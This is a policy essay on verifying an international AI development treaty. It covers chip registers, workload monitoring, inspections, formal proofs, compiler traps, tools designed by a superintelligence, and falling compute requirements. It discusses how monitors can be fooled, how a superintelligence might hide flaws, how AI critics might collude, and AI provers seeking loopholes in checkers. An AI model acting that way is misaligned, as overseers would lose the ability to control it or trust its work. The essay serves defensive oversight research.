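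### Confirming that they stay there

A register of chips goes out of date as soon as somebody moves one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways of checking the register. Inspectors can visit, count the chips and set up cameras, or the chips can report their own location.

Inspection visits would work today. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already runs over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 other sensors, and has more than 23,000 seals in place, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Chip counts and intact seals are evidence that an ordinary official can understand, which is valuable in an institution that has to justify itself to the public. But inspectors need access, and the draft treaty suggests that they be able to reach any declared cluster within 12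 hours from an airport with international flights. That is fast enough to interrupt a forbidden run on 10,000 chips, but not one on 100,000.

The remote method uses a secret number, called a private key, stored inside each chip. Servers in known places send the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with the key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that whatever signed it is within 1,500 kilometres. Using several servers can narrow the location down to a general area. The evidence costs little to collect and reveals little about the owner's business.

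Location reporting fails if somebody extracts the chip's key, because a small computer at the declared site could then sign the replies while the real chip worked somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the key the main security issue and say that location reporting probably needs better chip security than existed in 2024. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected that developing good mechanisms would take another two to five years. Existing chips would need a software update, which owners could refuse to install. Scher and colleagues therefore treat such updates as a supplementary check, useful against private smugglers but not against a determined state.

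### Checking what they are doing

Inspectors also need to know what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. Companies' legitimate use of them is mostly inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do tasks. The same chips can also train a new model, and the two uses look the same from the outside.

One approach is to account for all of the chips' time. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours at the slower speed used above. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours every 90 days, so the forbidden run would take up about 3% of them. Inspectors could rule it out by accounting for at least 97% of the time. The operator supplies a log of every job, and the inspectors rerun a random sample to see whether they get the declared results. If 3% of the logged chip time is false and a rerun always exposes a false entry, rerunning 100 random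 slices of equal chip time has about a 95% chance of exposing at least one false entry.

That calculation overstates the inspectors' chance of catching a cheat, because a capable one would design false entries to survive the rerun. Baker and colleagues list detecting such code and data as an open problem. The rerun also needs a computer that both sides trust, since the operator fears theft and the inspectors fear tampering. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from MIRI, suggests instead that each side supply a computer it trusts and that the two sides compare the results under controlled conditions. Network taps, which copy the data passing between machines, would help to confirm that the log is accurate. The system is meant to be quick to install in existing data centres.

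*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit at the data centre's boundary and record a timestamped hash of all traffic. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing the data even slightly changes the code. The operator could later show that the declared jobs match the recorded codes without handing over all the data in advance. The design is still schematic, and it does not deal with hidden chips or whether a declared job is allowed.

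A simpler approach relies on chips having to exchange far more data to train a model than to answer questions in text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of chips, with fast connections inside each group but only slow ones to the outside. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, and think that limiting the connections would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. But a group of 128 chips could still complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP on its own in three to eight months, so the groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would have to check occasionally what each group had been doing.

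Electrical measurements could supply some of those checks. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil outside the chip to record 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip used for most AI work. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to permitted activity (idling and inference) so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When the operator alternated training with declared inference, the model detected all 188 episodes, typically after three seconds.

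These are very good results for a cheap sensor, but they come from a small test. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce over 1,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals. Kimpson also found that the method can fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording what normal work looks like, so somebody trustworthy would have to supervise that recording.

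Cryptography offers stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system that lets a provider prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70–95 times, which is far too much for routine use on every answer. The proof also covers only the computation that the operator chooses to prove, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the chips' time.

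Most of these methods are better at confirming that no training is happening than at supervising training that is allowed. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui 2026) supports work on the easier task but warns against relying on it too much. Plan A would start with inference and add verified training later. The draft treaty avoids part of the technical problem by using human inspectors. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must show them all the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. This is slow but might be bearable if there were only a few such runs.

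The technical tools are not ready to police a treaty. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that, without substantial further research, states could probably get around both the devices built into chips and those attached from outside. The field has grown since then. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day meeting on the subject in May 2026. But *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a December survey by a self-described non-expert, finds that the tools are still not ready to deploy and that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Under the draft treaty, too, if inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and the inspectors check that they stay off.

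Baker and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the use of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for three months would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the treaty's limit. Even if all the methods they describe matured, an enforcement body would need other means to catch the smaller projects that the treaty forbids.

### Human auditors with full access

Choussat and Khoja, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) that governments do not need to wait for better devices. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would each have inspectors working inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. They could also question employees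 and walk around the data centres.

Much of the information inspectors would need already exists. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and constantly save logs of experiments. Inspectors with access to these records could enforce rules that no electrical sensor could check, such as a ban on AI systems designing their successors without supervision. Anyone forging the records would have to keep the code, messages, chip records and employees' accounts consistent with one another. AI systems could help read the logs, but inspectors should probably bring their own, because the company being inspected could benefit if its system overlooked something.

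One objection is that no company or government would reveal so much to a competitor. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are leaking anyway, through spies, cyberattacks and staff who change jobs. This reply is reasonable for two countries that are already close competitors and want to slow down together. It is weaker for a handover, where the aim is to stop the knowledge of how to build a superintelligence from spreading at all. An inspector who can read everything in a laboratory can also learn how to repeat its work. The enforcement body would therefore have to restrict who saw the most dangerous material, and most of its staff would not have full access.

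Inspectors inside known companies also cannot see a project elsewhere. To find one, Choussat and Khoja rely on production records, satellite images and electricity data, so their proposal still needs the chip register. They compare the proposal to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted warheads by hand at each other's bases for more than two decades. Those inspections show that rivals can accept intrusive visits, though a warhead is easier to recognise than a forbidden line of research.

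The AI Futures Project has proposed a less intrusive form of auditing that companies could begin before any treaty. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) asks AI companies to report regularly how they use their compute and to let outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly every limit on AI development requires these audited reports, even one that does not mention compute, because a company could break the limit by using chips that the auditors do not know about.

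Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out the procedure:

1. The company logs every job, with details such as the chip-hours it used, who ran it and what model or data it involved.
2. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, convert different chips to a common unit, and estimate how much hardware stood idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of some randomly chosen projects.
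4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

In their example, a company that spends 66% of its compute on making AI more capable cuts that share to 20% and uses much of the difference to serve customers. They think their basic procedure would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

An error of 6% is small enough for checking a cut from 66% to 20%, but too large for enforcing a ban. In the data centre with 10,000 chips, 6% of the compute over 90 days is about 1.3 million chip-hours, enough for nearly two runs of 10^24 FLOP. The disclosures would still help prepare for a handover, because companies and auditors would practise keeping and checking the records that a stricter system needs.

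### What a superintelligence could add

A superintelligence could probably help most with the initial count. Human inspectors would struggle to find chips that somebody bought years ago or that a government is hiding. Before handing over enforcement, a superintelligence could search sales records, satellite images and electricity data far more thoroughly than they could, and give them a nearly complete register. People could check many of the entries by visiting the sites, but they could not easily check that nothing had been left out.

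A superintelligence could also design hardware that is hard to tamper with. Scher and Thiergart describe one human design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A secure processor sits beside the AI chip and checks its work, and a case around both could destroy the chip if anybody tried to open it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how such processors could issue receipts for the data that chips process, which an inspector could use to reconstruct how somebody made a model. One unsolved problem is that an operator might do part of the computation elsewhere and bring in the results disguised as training data, so the receipts would understate the size of the training run. A superintelligence might find a way to detect this, or to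 make the protective case much harder to defeat.

Better cryptography might be even more useful. If a superintelligence could reduce the overhead of proofs like FlashProve's from 70–95 times to almost nothing, and extend them to training, a company could prove that it had followed the rules without showing anybody its code. Inspectors could then police dangerous methods without having to learn them. Mathematicians can also check a proof system without trusting whoever invented it, which is much harder with a physical device. The proofs would still need to be tied to reliable counts of chips and chip-hours, since they wouldn't cover undeclared machines.

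People might eventually develop most of this without help. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to address every implementation problem they identified, though many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. For large declared data centres, a superintelligence might therefore mainly save years of research. An enforcement body that did not trust the devices the superintelligence left could still use cameras, seals, meters and visits, and order owners to switch off any chips it could not check. People would lose some of the AI services those chips provide, and the body would need enough public support to keep the chips switched off.

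## Checking and maintaining tools designed by a superintelligence

An enforcement body could manage with cameras, seals and shutdown orders, but devices designed by a superintelligence would probably make enforcement much cheaper. Officials would then depend on machinery that no human could have invented, and they would have to keep it working for decades after the superintelligence was gone.

### Trusting the designer or checking the product

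People can rely on a tool because they trust its designer or because they have checked it. Checking matters even though the handover assumes an aligned superintelligence, because nobody can see from the outside whether a system is aligned, and a well-meaning designer can still make mistakes. A government that had no part in building the superintelligence would have even less reason to trust its intentions. If people can check the tools, they depend much less on those intentions.

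*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, lists six techniques for delegating a task to a person or a machine: choose the agent carefully, inspect how it works, limit what it can do, explain the request clearly, reward cooperation and monitor the results. In this case, people cannot confirm that they chose the superintelligence well, and rewards give little incentive to a system that is about to leave. The other four techniques apply to the tools as well as their designer. Engineers can inspect a device, restrict what it can send, state exactly what it is for and monitor how it performs.

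The same paper discusses a system for monitoring weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. Peterson and colleagues think people would trust it only if its design was open and all sides switched it on at once, so that nobody had to rely on the honesty of a single institution. They also warn that whoever gets the system working first might use the advantage to attack, and they know of no simple solution. A superintelligence could avoid most of this danger by giving finished devices to every party on the same day.

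### A specification, a proof and a small checker

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Formal verification offers the same advantage for programs and theorems. It has three steps:

1. People write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For a device that records a data centre's traffic, it might require the record to contain a hash of every message that crosses the boundary, in the right order, and forbid the device to send out anything else.
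2. A person or a machine writes a proof that the program meets the specification. The proof is a chain of small steps, each of which follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule.
3. A checking program goes through the chain and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule.

It doesn't matter how clever or dishonest the prover is, because a false step fails the check. People have to understand the specification, which may be a page or two long, and trust the checker, which can be small enough for experts to read in full.

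A proof that OpenAI's models produced in October 2026 is a good example of a result that is easier to check than to understand. It proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than at the worst one. According to 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, the next day. It later made both public. Following the argument takes expert knowledge, since it relies on a newly constructed differential equation. But someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read the statement, which still takes some training, and run the checker.

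Translating a proof into Lean used to be the slow part. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a large group of mathematicians worked from December 2020 to July 2022 to confirm one difficult result. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes translating a well-known theorem about fluid flow into Lean in about 48 hours. The resulting code was 414,000 lines long, which would take a person 230 hours to read at two seconds per line.

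*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes a release with an index of twelve main statements. The index lists the axioms behind each statement and the file that contains it. Readers who want to know whether the Lean code expresses the right theorems can check those twelve statements instead of reading all 249 pages. They can also repeat the verification with a second, independent checker.

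A second checker is worth having because the first may be faulty. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that can let a false proof through. AI systems may also look for loopholes that get their work accepted. The post therefore recommends some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, though it still considers such code an important signal. About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in early October came with Lean code, and none of the three papers since retracted did. This is weak evidence that papers with Lean code are more reliable, because a single sign error accounts for all three retractions. OpenAI also seems to consider results without Lean code less certain. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some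 of the unformalized results could have issues."

An enforcement body would be checking proofs from a prover far more capable than any today. It should probably require the proofs to be in a simple format and have several countries each write their own small program to check them.

### What a proof does not cover

Unlike a theorem about waves, a device in a data centre needs more than a proof, because the proof is about a mathematical description of the device, and that description may be wrong or incomplete.

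The specification may also not match what people meant. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people need to check the formal statement even when a machine has checked the proof. *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes an example from December 2026, involving six papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which disproves a famous conjecture. The papers also say that there are infinitely many, but the checked theorem does not cover that.

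A similar gap in a monitoring device could be dangerous. Suppose a monitor provably reports every training run above 10^24 FLOP. An owner could train a model in twenty stages of 10^23 FLOP, each starting from the weights from the previous stage. The monitor would meet its specification and report nothing. No proof can find this sort of mistake, so people have to look for it, for instance by paying teams to try to cheat the device before anyone relies on it.

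Every proof depends on its assumptions. In cryptography, these usually include that certain calculations are too hard for anyone to carry out. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that it had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about how hard some problems are. According to 杨, hundreds of papers had relied on the conjecture, and turning the discovery into faster algorithms will take much more work. The result shows that experts can be wrong for decades about what is hard, though it doesn't provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem. A superintelligence might know of other such errors, so people should ask it for tools that rest on as few unproved assumptions as possible.

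For software, the most important assumption is often about the chip it runs on. Peterson and colleagues' best example of software that seems secure is seL4, the core of an operating system. It has a formal proof of security, and they say it withstood a simulated attack that no other software has withstood. They add that its security depends on an accurate model of the hardware, among other things.

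Inspectors could check whether chips match their design by taking apart a random sample and comparing the circuits with the published plans. Suppose a country slips 1,000 chips with disabled monitors, enough for a forbidden training run, into a batch of a million. Inspectors would have to dismantle about 3,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the altered ones. At the 2025 price of an H100, that would cost over $90 million, which a group of governments could afford. The calculation assumes that inspectors would notice the change in any altered chip they examined, but they might miss a very small one.

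Someone could also alter a chip after it passed inspection. Seals, cameras and protective cases make that harder. Inspectors could arrive without warning, replace a few monitoring devices and take the old ones away to examine.

### Rebuilding tools by a separate route

People check tools with other tools, and those may be compromised too. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how a compiler could hide a trap. A compiler translates source code, which programmers can read, into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson's altered compiler had two secret functions. When it translated the program that checks users' passwords, it added a password that only the attacker knew. When it translated the source code of a new compiler, it added both functions to that compiler. The attacker could then delete the two functions from the compiler's source code. Programmers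 who read the source code would find nothing wrong, but any compiler they built from it using the altered compiler would contain the trap.

If a superintelligence had written the compilers, the proof checkers and the software that runs chip factories, people could have this problem at every level at once. The countermeasure is to rebuild a tool by a separate route and compare the results. For a compiler, it works roughly like this:

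1. Programmers take the suspect compiler's source code and translate it with a second compiler from an unrelated team.
2. They use the resulting program to translate the same source code again.
3. They compare the product, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source, and the process always gives the same output for the same input, the two compiled versions should be identical. A difference may have a harmless cause, but the programmers will know where to look.

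The second compiler doesn't have to be good, or even entirely trustworthy, as long as it doesn't contain a matching trap. An enforcement body could therefore store computers and compilers from before the superintelligence, and several governments could each run the comparison on their own machines. Proof checkers suit this method because they are small. Too few factories can make advanced chips for the method to suit them, but a traffic recorder or a seal reader could probably use older, simpler chips that many factories can make.

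Rebuilding shows that a tool matches its published design, but not that the design is good. If the superintelligence had hidden a weakness in the design, every rebuilt copy would contain it.

### Ordinary programs in place of a governing AI

Hidden weaknesses are easier to find in a simple design. Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, proposes "mediated control", in which an advanced AI writes ordinary programs with fixed rules, or step-by-step procedures for people to follow, but runs nothing itself. People then decide whether to use them, ideally through elected bodies or a referendum. Rivelli argues that language models are a poor choice for controlling critical systems because they choose their words partly at random and sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. A program with fixed rules is more predictable, and engineers can test it, audit it and sometimes prove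 it correct.

Rivelli requires the AI to build the code from separate modules that engineers can test one at a time, and to explain in writing how each module works and what it contributes to the whole. Rivelli also requires engineers to monitor the programs while they run, because even a simple program with fixed rules can behave in ways that nobody could have predicted without running it.

The handover goes further than Rivelli's plan, because the AI would leave after writing the programs. Rivelli suggests that experts ask the AI to explain any system that is almost too complex for human minds, but they could not do this once the AI had left. So the superintelligence would have to reject any design that people could not understand unaided, even if it worked better than the alternatives.

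Rivelli concedes that some programs might be beyond human comprehension even with good documentation, and that some problems might need neural networks, which would bring back the unpredictability. Both limits matter for checking chips. Fixed rules suit counting chips, inspecting seals and comparing hashes, but they may not suit recognising disguised training from electrical measurements, since Kimpson's detector is a statistical model. For such cases, Rivelli suggests a hybrid in which fixed rules stay in control and a learned model does jobs such as spotting anomalies. That seems sensible for an enforcement body, because a false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary inspection, whereas a learned model with the power to shut down data centres could do a lot of damage by mistake.

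Rivelli also admits that no framework can guarantee safety against an advanced AI that tries to deceive people. Readable code helps only if readers can recognise a trap, and a superintelligence could presumably write code that looks harmless to every human expert.

### Setting AI systems to check each other

Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can get help checking and maintaining these tools from AI systems they do not trust. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that people can divide the work among several systems, so nobody needs to build a single superintelligent agent and then worry about its loyalty. Some AI models compete to propose plans, and others compete to criticise them. Humans choose a plan with advice from competing systems, specialised AI agents carry it out in small steps, and separate systems monitor the work and report to people.

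The AI systems could collude, but Drexler argues that collusion is easy only under certain conditions, such as when a small number of similar systems communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. Designers can make it harder by using many systems with different training and opposing goals, restricting what passes between them, and limiting what each knows about the wider situation. They can also design the checks so that a single honest critic is enough to expose a deception. Much of this is good practice even without the risk of collusion, because diverse critics also catch ordinary mistakes.

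For the handover, this would mean giving the superintelligence's designs to a range of critics. If five critics each independently had a 60% chance of reporting a hidden flaw, all five would miss it about 1% of the time. Real critics would do worse, because systems with similar training tend to overlook the same things. People must also be able to tell whether a critic is right. That is fairly easy when the critic can demonstrate the flaw, for example by showing inspectors how to open a seal without leaving a mark. If no critic reports anything, people learn much less, especially if the critics are far less capable than the designer.

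The critics Drexler describes are superhuman at their own tasks. A ban on rival superintelligence would probably cover them, even if they only answered questions, because somebody could copy their weights and use them for something else. People would therefore have to do most of this checking before the handover. Drexler's argument also makes the plan less dependent on its boldest assumption. If competing systems that nobody trusts can produce trustworthy designs, people could get their verification tools without first being sure that one superintelligence is aligned.

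### Repairs and new chips

Devices that pass every check will still need repairs, because people will go on finding flaws in them. Experience with ordinary software suggests that fixing flaws may be harder than finding them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses AI models to search for security flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. On 2 November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Garrity's own account, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), adds that since 8 September total findings had grown by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed by 15.

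The ledger probably understates the repairs. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, and that the ledger marks 217 of them as "fixed". Patches take time, but even the higher figure leaves more than 4,400 reported flaws without a known patch, and a patch protects only the people who install it.

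The main cause seems to be a shortage of people. In an earlier update, Anthropic described the human capacity to assess flaws, report them and produce patches as the bottleneck. False reports use up some of that capacity. The maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, looked at 34 of Anthropic's reports and said that 19 described no vulnerability and that six of the flaws were minor. KIberblick runs a much smaller search and tests every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, so careful checking may be worth more than a longer list.

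An enforcement body would have some advantages over software maintainers with thousands of reports to read. It would look after far fewer programs, and it could pay people to maintain them full time. But each repair would change a device that rival governments had agreed to trust. Every government would want to check the new version, and in the meantime violators could exploit the flaw. The governments should therefore agree on an emergency procedure in advance, such as switching off the affected chips until every government has approved the repair.

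The enforcement body could publish a hash of each flaw it finds before it reveals the details, as Anthropic does with the findings in its ledger. Outsiders could later confirm that the details match the hash. This would let the body prove when it learned of a flaw without telling violators how to use it.

Even if nobody found a flaw, engineers would have to update the tools for new chips. They would have to revise the hardware model behind each proof and, for any detector that relies on measurements, record again what normal activity looks like. The enforcement body could require manufacturers to submit new designs before production and approve them only if the monitoring works. It could also ask manufacturers to keep the monitoring circuits the same from one generation to the next, which would save effort but leave old weaknesses in place for longer.

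Because AI chips usually last only a few years, a better device could reach most data centres fairly soon. Peterson and colleagues recommend similar gradual replacement for insecure software, and compare it to building codes that require owners to add earthquake reinforcement when they renovate. They are not optimistic that companies will change voluntarily. Most techniques for secure computing have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but a multi-trillion-dollar industry depends on insecure foundations, and few companies want to rebuild them. An enforcement body could make replacement compulsory.

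### Keeping people who understand the tools

Repairing a device takes more understanding than checking it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher comments on another of OpenAI's proofs. OpenAI's paper explains the routine setup at length, then introduces the crucial idea deep in the text as if it were obvious. The proof has a Lean version, but the researcher says it brings no understanding. Similarly, an engineer could confirm that a device meets its specification without knowing how to adapt it to a new chip.

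Staff can best learn how the tools work before the superintelligence leaves. They could take each tool apart, rebuild it from its documentation and repair faults that somebody else had planted, without asking the superintelligence for help. If they failed, the superintelligence could simplify the tool or improve the documentation, and a new group could try. A tool that no group managed to repair should not be part of the handover, however well it works.

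The knowledge would then have to survive changes of staff. If a tenth of the staff left every year, about 35% of those who had learned directly from the designer would remain after ten years and 12% after twenty. Success could speed up the loss, because if nobody tried to cheat for ten years, the staff would get little practice and governments would see less reason to pay them, while chip and AI companies would be offering the same engineers other jobs. The body could stage regular exercises in which one team tries to cheat and another tries to catch it. It could also give its engineers useful work using similar skills, such as protecting power grids.

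Automation could weaken these skills as well. When an AI can formalise a long theorem in two days, few people have a practical reason to learn to do it by hand. The enforcement body would still need some people who can, because the specification is the part of a proof that humans have to get right. Having such people in several countries would be safer, because a budget cut or change of government in one country would not end the expertise everywhere.

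### Relying on weaker AI assistants

Even a well-trained staff would probably need AI assistants for some of this work. The assistants would not have to be superintelligent, since the models of 2026 can already write formal proofs and find thousands of software flaws. A ban on large training runs could still allow the use of existing models. The staff would need to trust an assistant more for some tasks than for others.

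| Task | How staff could check the work | What they would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Updating a proof after a design change | Run several independent proof checkers | Nothing about the assistant, if the specification is right |
| Searching for flaws | Ask for a demonstration of each flaw | That the assistant has reported everything it found |
| Sorting records of chip use | Recheck a random sample by hand | Its judgement of rare or unusual jobs |
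| Explaining an inherited design | Compare assistants from unrelated developers; try a repair based on the explanation | That the explanation leaves out nothing important |

Explaining designs is the riskiest of these tasks, because staff would ask for an explanation only when they did not understand something, and would then find it hard to notice an error. This is another reason to make the superintelligence's designs simple enough for staff to understand without help.

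The staff would depend on these assistants but would not necessarily be dominated by them. Pettit objects to unchecked power, and an assistant has little power if it only answers questions and the staff can switch it off or replace it with a competitor's, whereas nobody could switch off or replace a superintelligence that was enforcing non-proliferation.

The difference could disappear if all the assistants had the same origin, for example if the superintelligence had trained them or developers had distilled them from its outputs. A hidden loyalty or a blind spot could then pass to every assistant, much as Thompson's trap passed from one compiler to the next. The enforcement body should therefore use at least some assistants that developers trained without the superintelligence's help.

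Staff could also fall into the habit of approving whatever the assistants recommend. Managers could measure this by slipping deliberate mistakes into the assistants' work and counting how many the staff catch. The body could also work for a few weeks each year with every assistant switched off, relying on chip counts, seals and shutdown orders. If it could not do even that, whoever supplied the assistants would have a great deal of power over it.

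Pressure to upgrade the assistants may be the hardest to resist. Violators would use AI too, both to find flaws in the monitoring devices and to disguise their work. If the enforcement body tried to keep up by asking for a stronger assistant every few years, it would eventually be asking for something like the superintelligence that had left. It could avoid this only if its rules also limited the AI that violators could build, so that its assistants needed to be only somewhat better than the best system a hidden project could produce.

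## Limiting research as training needs less compute

A hidden project could build more capable AI with better methods as well as with more chips. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a training run that now takes a large data centre may eventually fit on hardware that nobody tracks. To keep its chip limits effective, an enforcement body will probably have to restrict research too, which is harder to observe than chips and harder to forbid in a free society.

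### Why a fixed limit weakens

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves at regular intervals. Then

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

where C0 is the number of FLOP needed at the start, t is the time since then, and h is the halving time. A hundredfold fall takes log2(100), or about 6.6, halving times. That is about 4.4 years if h is 8 months and about 27 years if h is 4 years.

Such a fall would matter to inspectors because it would cut the time 1,000 H100s need for the equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP run from nearly eight years to 29 days.

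Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, that as training needs less compute, governments would have to keep lowering the training threshold for monitored data centres and monitor smaller and smaller clusters everywhere else. If the compute needed halves every 8 months, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip in under three years. Barnett thinks control through chips would probably become infeasible once one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and Thiergart add that hardware also improves, so the same money buys more computing power each year.

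Violators could also use distributed training, which combines many small clusters over a network. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent group might disguise its traffic.

### Estimates of the halving time

Estimates of h range from about 2 to 18 months. For some years the usual figure was 8 months, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed fell threefold each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated a similar 3.5-fold fall. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because several well-known estimates of six to eight months measure different things, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

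Ho raised the estimate in February 2026, guessing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the compute requirement falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor lies between 2 and 50. The evidence is poor because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, and Ho admits that the guess might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher figure for how fast developers catch up with an existing capability. The builders of a rival superintelligence would also be catching up, though they might not have access to the first one's methods.

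The newest estimate is lower. In October, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four earlier estimates and estimated that the compute needed falls 2.5-fold each year, halving every 9 months (range 4 to 20 months). However, the main estimate in the pool measures the compute needed to run a model, while the other three measure the compute needed to train one.

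Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using public designs from 2019 to 2025 on public text collections from the same years, with up to 10^19 FLOP per run. The compute needed for a given test score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. They warn that such small runs probably miss improvements that matter at larger sizes.

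| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 months | 1.1 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 5 years |
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 18 months | 10 years |

Nine months seems a reasonable halving time to plan around. But an enforcement body should also check whether its plans would still work with a halving time of 3.6 months, since Ho's guess is specifically about training.

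### Whether progress needs large experiments

All these rates come from years when companies kept building larger data centres. A ban would stop that growth, and researchers disagree about how much of the progress would stop with it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained old and new kinds of language model at several sizes. Most refinements they tested gave small efficiency gains that did not depend on size. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over the older LSTM design in larger runs. The transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data together account for 88% of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. They estimate that efficiency improved 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 for runs of the size common at the end of that period, but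 perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP. If gains depend this much on scale, legal limits on compute might slow algorithmic progress substantially.

Large experiments may also be needed to find the best methods. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers from the University of Chicago report that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

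An earlier paper is less encouraging for the enforcement body. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow progress dramatically. This is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' findings, because a method can be invented on eight chips even if its full benefit appears only in a large run.

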